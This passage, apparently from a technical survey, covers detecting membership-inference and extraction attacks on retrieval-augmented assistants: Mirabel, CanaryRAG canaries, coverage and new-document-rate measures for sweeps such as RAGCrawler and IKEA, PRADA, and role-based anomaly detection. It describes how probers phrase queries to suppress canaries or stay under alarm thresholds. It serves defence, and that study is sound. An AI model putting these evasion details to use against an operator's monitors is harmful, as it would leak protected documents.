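- The threshold is 0.643 + 0.055, or about 0.70.

Mirabel would flag a question whose best match scored 0.78 but not one whose best match scored 0.65. The threshold changes only gradually with its inputs. It would be 0.77 with a million documents, and 0.73 with 10,000 documents and a stricter *ρ* of 0.01.

Step 1 can be difficult in practice. Large databases often save time by comparing a question with only the passages most likely to match, so they never compute most of the scores. The operator would then have to estimate *m* and *s* from a random sample of the collection.

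### How well Mirabel detects probes

Choi and colleagues tested Mirabel and a GPT-4o judge on three public collections of medical and scientific papers, using the Interrogation Attack and two membership attacks that are more explicit, S²MIA and MBA. S²MIA supplies the first half of a document and checks how well the system completes it, and MBA checks whether the system can fill in missing words. In this table, recall is the share of probes the detector caught, and the ranges cover the three collections.

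| Attack | Judge: accuracy | Judge: recall | Mirabel: accuracy | Mirabel: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S²MIA | 0.72–0.75 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.84–0.88 | 0.93–1.00 |
| MBA | 0.73–0.75 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.85–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Interrogation Attack | 0.48–0.50 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.72–0.83 | 0.71–0.84 |

The test set understates the judge's performance. Half of it was attack queries about documents in the collection, which a detector was supposed to flag. The other half, which a detector was supposed to ignore, mixed ordinary questions with attack queries about documents not in the collection. The judge also flagged many of the attack queries in this second half, and these counted as errors, although most operators would want to be alerted to them.

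Choi and colleagues also ran the test with ordinary questions as the only negatives. The judge's accuracy on S²MIA and MBA then rose to between 94% and 100%, higher than Mirabel's in every case. Mirabel did better on natural-sounding probes, which the judge almost never detected.

Mirabel also raised false alarms. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, it caught every S²MIA probe (recall 1.0), but its accuracy was 0.844, so false alarms made up the remaining 0.156 of the test set. Half of the test set was negatives, so Mirabel flagged 0.156 / 0.5, or about 31%, of them. Choi and colleagues had set *ρ* to 0.05, which should have produced a false alarm rate of 5%.

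Those negatives include the attack queries about absent documents, but leaving them out doesn't solve the problem. With ordinary questions alone, the same calculation gives about 25% on NFCorpus and 26% on SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers. On the third collection, TREC-COVID, Mirabel flagged none of the ordinary questions, but there were only 50.

The excess is larger than the comparison with 5% suggests, because the formula leaves out two smaller terms that would lower the threshold. If the scores in the worked example were independent and followed a bell curve, only about 0.3% of innocent questions would exceed 0.70.

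The bell-curve assumption is therefore probably the problem. Choi and colleagues removed the top score and ran a statistical test, which did not reject the assumption. But failing to reject an assumption is weak support for it, and the test is least informative at the very top of the range, where Mirabel relies on the assumption most. Many honest questions have one document that answers them, and a good search system gives that document a high score.

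### Hiding the suspected target

When Mirabel flags a question, the system removes the suspected target from the results, moves the next passage up and answers as usual. Choi and colleagues call this detect-and-hide. The prober receives the sort of answer the system would give if the document were absent. A refusal would suggest to the prober that the document is in the collection, because Mirabel flags a question only when a very close match exists.

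Hiding worked well against the attacks tested. Averaged over the three collections, MBA's accuracy at judging membership fell from 87% to 57%, and the Interrogation Attack's fell from 84% to 53%, where blind guessing gives 50%. On TREC-COVID alone, MBA was still right 64% of the time.

Ordinary users pay for this protection with some of the passages they need. Choi and colleagues measured the loss with 200 questions from each of two public question sets, using part of Wikipedia as the collection and retrieving five passages per question:

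| | Natural Questions: normal | Natural Questions: hiding | TriviaQA: normal | TriviaQA: hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval recall | 22.2% | 17.2% | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Correct answers | 27.2% | 25.3% | 73.0% | 70.0% |

The comparison defense was a version of differential privacy, which adds random noise as the model writes its answer. It also brought the attacks much closer to random guessing, but it cut the share of correct answers on Natural Questions from 27.2% to 3.0%.

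Answer quality fell less than retrieval quality because another passage could often replace the hidden one. Wikipedia is a favourable test because it repeats many facts across articles. By contrast, a company may have only one document that sets out its current leave policy, and an employee who asks about that policy by name could get an answer that leaves it out. If the collection holds a draft or second copy of the target, hiding only the top match leaves the other version available, so the operator would need to group all versions and hide them together.

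### Testing Mirabel on newer attacks

Guan and colleagues (2026) tested the membership attack E-MIA against filters that read the prompt and systems that reword questions and answers, but not against Mirabel. Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, tested another membership attack, MEntA, against Mirabel. MEntA asks five broad questions about a document, and a second model then checks whether the answers follow from the prober's own copy.

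Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often Mirabel and an LLM judge flagged ordinary questions, again with *ρ* at 0.05:

| Collection | Judge: MEntA flagged | Judge: ordinary flagged | Mirabel: MEntA flagged | Mirabel: ordinary flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 6.1% | 3.3% | 73.8% | 59.6% |
| SCIDOCS | 26.3% | 15.1% | 99.1% | 88.1% |
| TREC-COVID | 5.8% | 7.6% | 45.4% | 51.8% |

Mirabel caught far more of the attack than the judge did, but mostly because it flagged far more queries overall. On TREC-COVID, both detectors flagged ordinary questions more often than MEntA's questions. Nguyen and colleagues explain that honest users cause the same similarity spikes when they refine a question or follow up on a topic, particularly in a collection where questions relate to specific documents.

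These false-alarm rates are much higher than those in Choi and colleagues' tests, and they come from a team with an interest in showing that its attack is hard to detect. The two teams used different embedding models and different samples of questions, and neither paper establishes which difference matters.

Mirabel's reported detection rates for MBA queries also differ: it caught 45–59% in Nguyen and colleagues' tests and at least 99% in Choi and colleagues'. This may be because some of Nguyen and colleagues' queries concerned absent documents, and Mirabel is not designed to flag such queries. If so, their tests would also understate its performance on MEntA. But even the lower false-alarm rate of 25% would make Mirabel unsuitable for generating alerts in a busy service, where legitimate questions vastly outnumber probes.

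Mirabel may still be useful as a safeguard that hides flagged documents without raising an alert. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often it flags MEntA's questions, but did not test whether the attack still works once the system hides the flagged documents. An operator could hide only documents whose existence is secret, such as the records of patients in a treatment programme. A mistaken flag would then give one user a poorer answer, and nobody would have to investigate it. The operator should still log each flag and the suspected document, since repeated flags for the same record would be much stronger evidence than a single flag.

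### Markers that show up in the answer

Questions and scores may indicate what a user is trying to get, and the answer shows what the model is about to disclose. Comparing the answer with the retrieved passages can detect copying, but a good answer also resembles its sources, and a prober can ask for the text in a disguised form. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different test, called CanaryRAG. It is based on a software security technique in which a program places a known value next to protected memory and stops if that value changes.

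CanaryRAG inserts random strings of characters, called canaries, into the retrieved passages just before they reach the model, leaving the stored documents unchanged. If the hospital accountant asks what radiotherapy cost last quarter, the model can answer with a figure from the budget without including the meaningless string next to it. If someone instead makes the model copy out the whole budget, the output will include the string too.

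The system checks the answer for canaries while the model is writing it. It holds back a short stretch of text at a time and releases it only if it finds none. If it finds one, it stops the answer.

A prober who knows about the canaries could tell the model to leave them out or to disguise its output. CanaryRAG therefore runs a second check at the same time, using a small model whose output the user never sees. This model receives the user's question and an instruction to reproduce a retrieved passage, including its canaries. If the question is ordinary, the model follows that instruction. If the question contains instructions to suppress or disguise the canaries, they tend to affect the second model too, and the missing canaries trigger the alarm.

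Xie and colleagues measured detection on a medical dataset:

| Type of attack | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prober makes no attempt to avoid canaries | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Prober tries to suppress canaries | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Prober tries to disguise the output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

The second check therefore accounts for most of the detection when a prober knows the system. Placing canaries only between passages, rather than at the start of sentences, lowered detection of the suppression attack from 94.1% to 88.4%, because a prober can then copy part of a passage without reaching a canary.

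In another test, two automated attacks made up to 1,500 attempts each to copy collections of 500 passages. The more successful attack recovered 97.4% of the medical passages from an undefended system and 1.6% from one with CanaryRAG. The most recovered from any of the three collections with CanaryRAG in place was 8.8%. The system kept answering new queries after each alarm, so an operator who suspended the account instead would lose less.

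CanaryRAG flagged between 0.08% and 0.15% of ordinary questions and hardly changed the quality of answers. Running the second model raised total computation to 1.9 times that of an undefended system but added almost no delay, because the two models work in parallel. A common alternative, using a model to summarise every passage first, took 4.8 times the computation and still let the attacks recover about two-thirds as much as with no defence.

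These false-alarm rates come from question-answering datasets, where users have little reason to ask for exact wording. A lawyer searching contracts with an assistant may want a clause quoted in full, and a faithful quotation could include a canary. Xie and colleagues reply that legitimate quotation usually concerns public texts such as statutes, which need no protection, but this doesn't hold for a firm's own contracts. An operator whose staff need quotations could provide them through a separate function that checks permissions and shows the original document, so the chat assistant never has to copy it.

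CanaryRAG also has little to detect when the model answers in its own words. Xie and colleagues included requests for paraphrase among their disguised attacks, but those requests still instructed the model to reproduce the passages. They leave out membership inference and do not try to stop a prober from asking for facts one at a time, which they call an extremely inefficient way to rebuild a collection. That approach takes a great many questions, and each adds a retrieval event to the log, under the same account unless the prober has several.

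## Detecting systematic sweeps of a collection

Checking queries one at a time reveals very little about a sweep made of ordinary questions. In *Connect the Dots*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built RAGCrawler, an automated attack that copies a collection by asking natural-sounding questions. A language model that judged the intent behind each question flagged 1.07% of them. Another common safeguard, having a model reword each question to remove any adversarial purpose before the search, raised RAGCrawler's average coverage of four collections from 69% to 74%. Yao and colleagues think this is because clearer questions retrieve more relevant and more varied passages.

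Suppose a subscriber asks a legal database about a tenancy dispute. The log records one person retrieving ten passages on tenancy. The subscriber's four-hundredth question may look just as harmless, even if the account has by then retrieved a third of the database. The operator can detect this only by comparing each retrieval with everything the same person retrieved earlier.

### Five measures of a sequence

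The simplest measure is the number of queries a user makes in an hour, a day or a month. It catches a script that runs all night, but it can't distinguish a heavy user from someone copying the collection, and it misses a slow sweep.

Coverage is the share of the collection that a user has retrieved so far. If *R<sub>i</sub>* is the set of documents that query *i* retrieved, and *N* is the number of documents the user may open, then coverage after *t* queries is

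$$C_t=\frac{|R_1\cup R_2\cup\dots\cup R_t|}{N}$$

The numerator counts each document once, however many times it was retrieved. *N* should exclude documents the user isn't allowed to open. Otherwise, an accountant who is allowed to open 2,000 of a hospital's 10,000 documents could retrieve all 2,000 and still show coverage of only 20%. Recording which documents a user has retrieved takes only one bit per document, or 1,250 bytes per user for a collection of 10,000.

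Coverage works poorly when the valuable part of a large collection is small. Someone who copies all 300 files about one merger from a collection of a million documents covers only 0.03% of it. Calculating coverage separately for each client, project or sensitivity label solves much of this problem.

The new-document rate looks only at recent behaviour. Over the last *w* queries it is

$$U_t=\frac{\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t}\left|R_i\setminus(R_1\cup\dots\cup R_{i-1})\right|}{\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t}|R_i|}$$

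The rate is the number of documents the user had never retrieved before, divided by the total number returned. It falls when someone works on the same subject for weeks, because the same documents keep returning. It also falls towards the end of a successful sweep, when few unseen documents remain. The rate also depends on how long the operator keeps document identifiers. If the operator deletes them after 90 days, a document the user last retrieved more than 90 days ago counts as new again.

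To measure how widely a user ranges, the operator first sorts the documents into *m* clusters by topic, using their embeddings or simply the existing folders. If *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of the user's retrieved passages that come from cluster *c*, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{c=1}^{m}p_c\log_2 p_c$$

Entropy is 0 when every passage comes from one cluster, and it reaches its maximum, log<sub>2</sub> *m*, when the passages come equally from all of them. Raising 2 to the power *H* gives the effective number of clusters. For example, a user who retrieves equally from two clusters has an entropy of 1 and an effective number of 2. Entropy is low for a user who copies a single cluster completely and, over a short window, for one who finishes each topic before starting the next. It stays high for a user who keeps rereading the same few documents in every cluster, even though that user is not sweeping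 the collection.

The last measure is the distance between successive queries, 1 − cos(*q<sub>t</sub>*, *q<sub>t−1</sub>*), where *q<sub>t</sub>* is the embedding of query *t*. A long run of large distances may mean that someone is sampling the whole collection. But honest users change the subject too, and a sweep can move through a collection in small steps.

These measures are designed to detect sweeps and can miss a targeted probe. Repeated retrievals of one document lower the new-document rate, so the prober would look less like a sweeper with each question. An operator who wants to catch both needs a separate count of repeats. Nguyen and colleagues, whose membership attack asks five questions about one document, suggest watching for a document that is retrieved repeatedly within a short time, though they did not test this. The system could then ask for stronger authentication or temporarily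 refuse to answer.

### Two users with the same number of queries

A hypothetical legal database holds 10,000 documents and returns ten per question. Two subscribers each ask 200 questions. One is sweeping the collection and retrieves documents evenly from all of it, while the other is a tax lawyer who retrieves only from the 500 documents on tax.

Assume that each query picks its *k* documents at random from a pool of *n*, that every document in the pool is equally likely, and that earlier queries make no difference. A query then misses any particular document with probability 1 − *k*/*n*, and *q* queries all miss it with probability (1 − *k*/*n*)<sup>*q*</sup>. The expected number of distinct documents is

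$$n\left[1-\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{q}\right]$$

For the sweeper this gives 10,000 × (1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>), or about 1,814. For the tax lawyer it gives 500 × (1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>), or about 491. By the same reasoning, the expected share of new documents in query *t* is (1 − *k*/*n*)<sup>*t*−1</sup>. If the database has 20 equal topic clusters and tax is one of them, the measures come out like this:

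| | Sweeper | Tax lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 200 | 200 |
| Passages returned | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Distinct documents | about 1,814 | about 491 |
| Coverage | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| New-document rate, last 20 queries | 83% | 2% |
| Entropy | about 4.3 | 0 |
| Effective number of clusters | about 20 | 1 |

Volume alone cannot distinguish these two people. Their coverage differs by a factor of less than four, while their new-document rates differ by a factor of nearly forty.

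In real use, people ask follow-up questions and some documents match almost anything, so retrieval is neither even nor independent. A user who makes 200 queries will therefore usually retrieve fewer distinct documents than the formula predicts. A prober with perfect knowledge of the index could exceed the prediction by never retrieving the same document twice, which would give 2,000 distinct documents. The example shows how the measures behave, but an operator has to learn normal values from the service's own log.

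### What RAGCrawler would look like in a log

Yao and colleagues define the prober's goal as choosing *B* queries to maximise

$$\frac{\left|\bigcup_{t=1}^{B}\mathcal{D}_k(q_t)\right|}{|\mathcal{D}|}$$

where the top is the set of distinct documents that the queries retrieved and the bottom is the size of the collection. This is the operator's coverage measure, for a user who may open everything. The prober can't see which documents the system retrieved and has to estimate progress from the answers, whereas the operator can calculate it exactly.

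With 1,000 queries and ten passages per query, RAGCrawler covered an average of 66.8% of the collection across four collections and four answer-writing models. IKEA covered 46.1%. RAGThief, an older attack that builds each query on the previous answer and uses overt instructions, covered 9.6%, and scored zero when GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. Yao and colleagues count a refused query as retrieving nothing, but a retrieval log would still hold the passages, so an operator might see more coverage than these figures suggest.

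They also counted the queries RAGCrawler needed to reach higher targets, up to a limit of 5,000. The last row of this table applies the formula for even draws to a collection of the same size:

| Collection | Queries to 50% | Queries to 70% | Queries to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare conversations | 209 | 568 | 2,434 |
| NFCorpus | 200 | 595 | 1,753 |
| SciDocs | 457 | 1,163 | 3,330 |
| TREC-COVID | 1,107 | 4,040 | not reached |
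| Even draws, calculated | 69 | 120 | 230 |

Even a good attack covers far less of the collection than uniform random draws would, probably because some documents are rarely the closest match to any natural question. Progress also slows as the attack continues. On TREC-COVID, the first half of the collection took 1,107 queries, and the next fifth took another 2,933. Some slowing is unavoidable. Yao and colleagues prove that a given query's expected gain can only shrink during a session, since the set of retrieved documents never does.

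These collections were small, since Yao and colleagues took only 1,000 documents from each dataset for the main tests, and collection size matters a great deal for detection. After 200 queries on NFCorpus, RAGCrawler had retrieved about 500 distinct documents among 2,000 retrieved passages. The tax lawyer in the example retrieved about 491 among 2,000. Their new-document rates over the whole period are almost equal, at about 25%, so an operator who relied on that measure would see no difference. Their coverage is clearly different, at 50% for RAGCrawler and 4.9% for the lawyer.

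In a large collection, by contrast, an operator would see a tiny coverage figure and a very high new-document rate. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the IKEA attack and reported an "extraction efficiency" of 0.87 over 256 queries on a dataset of about 112,000 medical conversations. This score is much like the one in the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, and is close to a new-document rate for the whole attack. Wang and colleagues also write that IKEA extracts over 91% of text chunks, but that can't be coverage, because even at 16 passages per query, 256 queries could return at most 4,096 passages, less than 4% of the dataset.

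The rate may not always be so high, since IKEA averaged only 24.5% in that benchmark. But the two measures complement each other, because coverage is more useful when a user could plausibly get through the whole collection, and the new-document rate is more useful when the collection is too large for that.

Coverage also depends on how many passages the system returns per query. On TREC-COVID, 1,000 RAGCrawler queries covered roughly 28% of the collection when the system returned five passages per query, and more than 60% when it returned 20. Limits should therefore count passages or documents, because a limit of 500 queries becomes much looser if the operator later increases the number of passages returned. Replacing the embedding model can also change coverage. With a different embedding model and Llama generating the answers, RAGCrawler's coverage of TREC-COVID rose from 49.4% to 76.5%,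 while its coverage of the healthcare conversations fell from 80.7% to 72.8%. After either change, the operator needs to measure normal behaviour again.

### Turning the measures into a running test

An operator could raise an alarm whenever the new-document rate goes above a fixed limit, but a single busy afternoon on a new subject would then set it off. A cumulative sum, a method long used in factory quality control, waits for the excess to persist. The operator divides a user's queries into batches and updates a running total after each one:

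$$S_j=\max\left(0,\;S_{j-1}+x_j-r\right)$$

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the new-document rate in batch *j*, and *r* is a reference value, set at the baseline rate plus some allowance for ordinary variation. The total *S<sub>j</sub>* rises when the rate is above *r* and falls when it is below. It never drops below zero, so a long quiet period can't build up a negative total that would delay detection of a later sweep. An alarm is raised when *S<sub>j</sub>* exceeds a chosen limit *h*.

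Suppose that the baseline is 0.40 and the allowance 0.10, so *r* is 0.50, and let *h* be 1.5. These values are invented. With batches of 20 queries, the sweeper and the tax lawyer produce these expected totals, calculated before rounding:

| Queries | Sweeper: rate | Sweeper: total | Lawyer: rate | Lawyer: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 21–40 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
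| 41–60 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 61–80 | 0.93 | 1.85 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 81–100 | 0.91 | 2.26 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The sweeper sets off the alarm after 80 queries, having retrieved about 769 documents, or 7.7% of the database. The tax lawyer's total rises at first, because a new user hasn't retrieved any documents before, and then drops back to zero.

Suppose someone steals the lawyer's password after the 200th query and starts an even sweep. The rate jumps from 2% to about 94%, and the alarm again takes 80 queries to go off. An operator who based the reference value on the lawyer's own recent behaviour, say 0.02 plus 0.10, would catch the intruder after 40. But the lower value can also cause false alarms when a person's work changes. If the lawyer moved from tax to another subject with 500 documents, the total would reach 1.52 after 80 queries and set off the same alarm. With the reference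 value of 0.50, it would never go above 0.39.

A cumulative sum of this kind would probably have missed RAGCrawler on NFCorpus, where the average rate over 200 queries was only about half the reference value *r*. For a small collection, the operator can compare a user's coverage with that of colleagues after the same number of queries, and raise an alarm when it is well above the highest colleague's. Running both tests adds little work, since they use the same stored record of who has retrieved what. A prober who keeps the rate just under *r* escapes the cumulative sum but takes longer to sweep the collection.

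### A forerunner from model theft

Security researchers faced a similar problem several years earlier, when the thing to protect was a model. A company may sell access to an image classifier, which takes a picture and returns a label. A thief can send it thousands of pictures, collect the labels and train a copy. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed to catch this by ignoring what any one picture looked like and testing how each client's pictures related to one another:

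1. For each new picture, find the closest picture in a stored selection of the client's earlier ones with the same label, and record the distance.
2. Once there are more than 100 distances, discard those more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. Calculate the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, *W*, which lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the distances follow a bell curve.
4. Raise an alarm if *W* falls below a threshold *δ*.

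The idea was that an honest client's distances would roughly follow a bell curve. Thieves of the time had few real pictures, so they had to make more by altering those in fixed steps, which produced spikes at particular distances.

Against a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks that used altered pictures after 120 to 140 of the 1,600 queries each would have made, with no false alarms. An attack that began with random pictures lasted 5,560 queries out of 10,000, because its queries gave PRADA nothing to detect until it changed its method. On road signs, PRADA missed one attack completely at the less strict threshold. A stricter threshold caught the attack after 440 queries but raised many false alarms on a simulated car. The car sent 30 pictures of each sign as it approached, so the distances between its pictures were small within a sequence and large between sequences.

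Later attacks, such as Knockoff Nets, defeated PRADA by querying the classifier with natural images from public databases, which don't produce the spikes. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) notes that PRADA was not designed to cover Knockoff Nets, and *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA insensitive to it and to two other attacks. Juuti and colleagues had already recognized that an attacker could also split the queries among several accounts or add useless ones to restore the bell curve. They estimated that padding would require at least three to ten extra queries for every useful one. *FDINet* (2023), which describes a later detector, found a comparable overhead of 252% to 581%.

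The distance test probably doesn't carry over to retrieval. Someone using a chat assistant asks several related questions and then moves on, which is the same pattern as the car approaching one sign after another. An implicit sweep also uses natural questions, much as Knockoff Nets uses natural pictures. But judging a client's whole sequence of queries does carry over. A RAG operator can also measure the loss directly, because the retrieval log lists the documents retrieved. PRADA had to infer theft from the distances between queries, because a classifier's labels don't show how much of the model the thief has learned.

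### How well sequence detectors work

There is little published evidence on this. Yao and colleagues recommend analysing the sequence of queries but do not test the approach. Xie and colleagues described CanaryRAG, published in April 2026, as to their knowledge the first systematic study of detection-based defences against extraction from RAG systems. CanaryRAG checks the model's output and does not track users across queries.

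Wang and colleagues tested a sequence detector as one of several defences against their own attack. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to distinguish sequences of attack queries from ordinary conversations, and compared it with a detector that looks for drift in meaning. The table gives the share of attacks each detector caught when the operator accepted false alarms on 1% or 10% of ordinary use. It also gives the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

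| Attack | Sequence: AUC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 10% | Drift: AUC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 99% |
| RAGThief | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 0.99 | 97% | 99% |
| IKEA | 0.76 | 3% | 24% | 0.75 | 0% | 11% |

DGEA and RAGThief use overt commands that a check on single queries could also have caught. The sequence detector found only 24% of IKEA attacks at a false-alarm rate few operators could tolerate, even though it was trained on data from all three attacks.

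Wang and colleagues' test of a detector against their IKEA attack doesn't settle whether the measures in this section work. They say the detector looked for suspicious queries and don't mention counting the retrieved documents. IKEA's questions are designed to resemble honest ones, but such a count would reveal its 0.87 extraction efficiency on medical conversations. The examples of ordinary use are another weakness. For these, Wang and colleagues cite a study that used language models to simulate conversations between people and chatbots, which may differ a lot from employees' searches of a company's files. The team also had an interest in showing that its attack was hard to detect.

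No published study appears to have tested coverage, the new-document rate or a cumulative sum on the logs of a working RAG service. An operator can run a small test by replaying several months of past retrievals and counting the false alarms, then adding simulated sweeps and counting how many documents each one retrieves before the alarm.

### Honest users who look like sweepers

Ordinary work can require documents from many parts of a collection. Ratnakar, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Retrieval to Cover Them All*, studied 6,221 help articles from Wix, a company that hosts websites. Someone setting up a site may need to connect a domain, change the template and arrange payments, and the articles on these subjects have little text in common. They grouped articles that people would need together into sessions averaging 7.9 documents. One search that returned eight articles found only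 41% of a session's documents, and finding 90% took 6.7 searches on average. Across 10,000 pairs of articles, similarity in meaning correlated only weakly with being needed together (about 0.2).

If that weak correlation is typical, a series of large jumps between queries is weak evidence of a sweep, and entropy over a single session is not much better. However, Ratnakar and colleagues built most of the sessions from synthetic sequences and none from logs of real users. Some of the sequences jumped to a random article 40% of the time, so the method itself would have weakened the correlation somewhat. The data also included groups of articles that experts had matched to customers' questions, and these groups support the general point more than the exact figure.

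New employees look like sweepers because they have no history. Their first query always has a new-document rate of 100%, and the rate may stay high for weeks if they spend their first month reading to learn the job. Comparing them with established colleagues would flag nearly all of them. It is fairer to compare their first month with the first months of earlier recruits, and to expect the rate to fall as they settle into the work.

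Audits are harder to distinguish from sweeps, because a good audit samples the whole collection on purpose. Its coverage, entropy and new-document rate may match those of a sweep, and a better formula would not separate them. Somebody commissioned the audit and set its scope and dates, but the log does not show this. If the operator records the scope and dates in advance, the detector can check that the auditor's retrievals stay within them.

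A migration script that copies a collection to a new system necessarily sweeps all of it. The script should normally read the database directly, under its own credentials, rather than go through the assistant. If it has to use the retrieval service, the operator can exempt its account from the alarm for particular documents and dates. Logging should continue during the exemption, because an intruder who took over the account could retrieve those documents without triggering the alarm.

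Research agents will probably cause the most trouble. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) describes a way to record their searches by giving an agent a person's question, capturing every query the agent then writes, and intercepting its calls to the search system to note which documents come back. This happens while the agent is working, so the record survives even if the agent never finishes its answer. This is another reason to log each retrieval before the model begins its answer, since a prober could otherwise keep retrievals out of the log by cancelling requests.

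Grouping an agent's searches is difficult without good identifiers. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 14 million real search requests, had to infer which queries belonged together. It paired about 200,000 queries with the nearest in time from the same internet address, used a language model to label each pair as the same session or different ones, and trained a classifier on the labels. An operator who logs the originating request with every retrieval event, as in the example record for the hospital accountant, can skip these steps.

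With that identifier, the operator can measure pace by counting requests and exposure by counting documents. Everything an agent retrieves should count towards the coverage of the person it works for, because a prober can use an agent. The new-document rate needs a separate baseline for work done through agents, which may retrieve more new documents in a minute than a person would in a day.

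## Detecting retrievals that do not fit the user's role

Suppose a payroll clerk at the hospital asks the assistant about disciplinary investigations six times in one month. The clerk has retrieved only a tiny share of the collection, so coverage looks normal. If the personnel site is open to all staff, the permission filter removes nothing. The requests are unusual only because payroll clerks rarely read about investigations. The role field in the log identifies the clerk's job, but the operator still needs a standard for which retrievals fit that job.

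### Four ways to decide what fits

The simplest standard is a written rule that links roles to document labels. For example, a rule might raise an alert when anyone outside the personnel department retrieves a file labelled "investigation". The rule doesn't block anything, so a badly written one wastes an investigator's time but doesn't affect anyone's answer. It also works from the first day. Hospitals often use such rules to audit patient records, flagging staff who open the record of a relative or co-worker. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*, point out that these rules seem logical but that little scientific study has tested whether they find improper access.

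An operator can also learn what is normal for a role by counting how often people in that role retrieve each label or topic. Comparing users with their own past behaviour requires no data about colleagues and suits the detection of stolen accounts. But Kamra, Terzi and Bertino (2007), in *Detecting Anomalous Access Patterns in Relational Databases*, warn that a very active user's individual profile fits past behaviour too tightly and causes false alarms, while an occasional user's profile is too vague to catch much.

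The remaining approach is to look for a record that connects the user's work to the document, such as a case assigned to the user. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database* notes that telling misuse from honest work often requires personnel records, organisation charts and project assignments, because the same action may be legitimate in another context.

| Standard | What it needs | What it misses | Honest users it flags |
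|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Accurate labels, and someone to maintain the rules | Misuse that nobody foresaw | People with unusual but proper duties |
| Colleagues' behaviour | Enough people who do similar work | Habits that the whole role shares | Specialists within the role |
| The user's own past | Weeks or months of history | Someone who has always overreached | People whose work has changed |
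| A work reason | Up-to-date records of cases and projects | Misuse of a case the person really handles | People doing work that nobody recorded |

Some detectors combine these standards. *A Fusion Model Based on Dynamic Web Browsing Behavior Analysis* scores each day of a person's web browsing against that person's earlier days and against a peer group, then merges the scores. An operator should also keep the separate scores, because a difference between them can help explain unusual retrievals. Retrievals that are new for the user but normal for the role suggest a new assignment, while those that are normal for the user but unusual for the role suggest a specialist, or someone who has long been retrieving more than the job requires. An intruder in a stolen account is likely to look unusual on both scores.

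### Six queries out of sixty

Suppose that 1% of payroll clerks' queries touch personnel investigations, and that the clerk made 60 queries in the month, of which six did. The expected number is 0.6. If each query had a 1% chance of touching an investigation, whatever the other queries were about, the probability of six or more would be

$$P(X\ge 6)=\sum_{x=6}^{60}\binom{60}{x}\,0.01^{x}\,0.99^{60-x}\approx 0.00003$$

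or about 3 in 100,000. It would be a mistake to read this as near-proof of wrongdoing, since the figure depends heavily on what the operator counts and on the assumption of independence.

The operator should count queries rather than passages, because the user chooses the query but the system chooses how many passages to return. One question about a disciplinary case may bring back five passages from the same file. If each of the clerk's 60 queries returned five passages, and six of those queries returned only passages from investigation files, 30 of the 300 passages would come from those files. With the same 1% rate, the formula gives 30 or more out of 300 a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. The evidence would seem overwhelming, although the clerk did the same thing.

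A search can return passages the user never asked for, such as the payroll summary in the hospital accountant's results, so the operator also needs a rule for which queries count as touching an investigation. One sensible rule is to count a query only if its top-ranked passage comes from an investigation file. The operator has to use the same rule to measure the 1% baseline.

Independence is the weaker assumption. People work on tasks, and the queries within a task tend to concern the same subject. Suppose that the clerk's 60 queries came from ten tasks of six queries each, and that a task either concerns an investigation throughout or doesn't concern one at all. If 1% of tasks do, then 1% of queries still touch investigations, but a single such task is enough to produce six of them. The probability of at least one in ten tasks is

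$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 0.096$$

or nearly 1 in 10, which is about 3,000 times the earlier figure. Real work falls somewhere between these two cases, since people do change the subject within a task.

Differences between colleagues have a similar effect. If one clerk in ten handles pay disputes and 10% of that clerk's queries are about investigations, while the other nine make no such queries, the average for the role is still 1%. The specialist has a 56% chance of making six or more such queries in any 60, and would trigger the alarm in most months.

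Instead of using the formula, an operator can estimate the probability from the log. To judge a month with ten sessions, a program draws ten whole sessions at random from colleagues' past records, counts the queries that touch investigations, and repeats this 10,000 times. The share of draws with six or more such queries is a fairer estimate, because each session keeps its related queries together. If some clerks are specialists, the program should draw all ten sessions from one randomly chosen colleague each time. Even if the true probability is 3 in 100,000, testing every employee against every label each week will produce regular false alarms.

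### How ControlNet works

Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ControlNet*, built a detector for RAG systems that compares users by what happens inside the language model. As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Texts on similar subjects tend to produce similar activations. ControlNet uses them as follows:

1. Collect some of a client's past legitimate queries and documents, called anchors. A client can be one user or, as in the experiment below, a role.
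2. Run the anchors through the model and store the activations from a chosen layer. Together these form the client's activation zone.
3. When a new query arrives, run it through the model and measure how far its activations lie from those of the anchors.
4. Accept the query if the distance is at most a threshold *τ*, and reject it otherwise.

The distance is called the activation shift index. If *a*(*q*) is the list of activations for the new query, and *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q<sub>n</sub>* are the anchor queries, then

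$$\mathrm{ASI}(q)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert a(q)-a(q_j)\rVert^2$$

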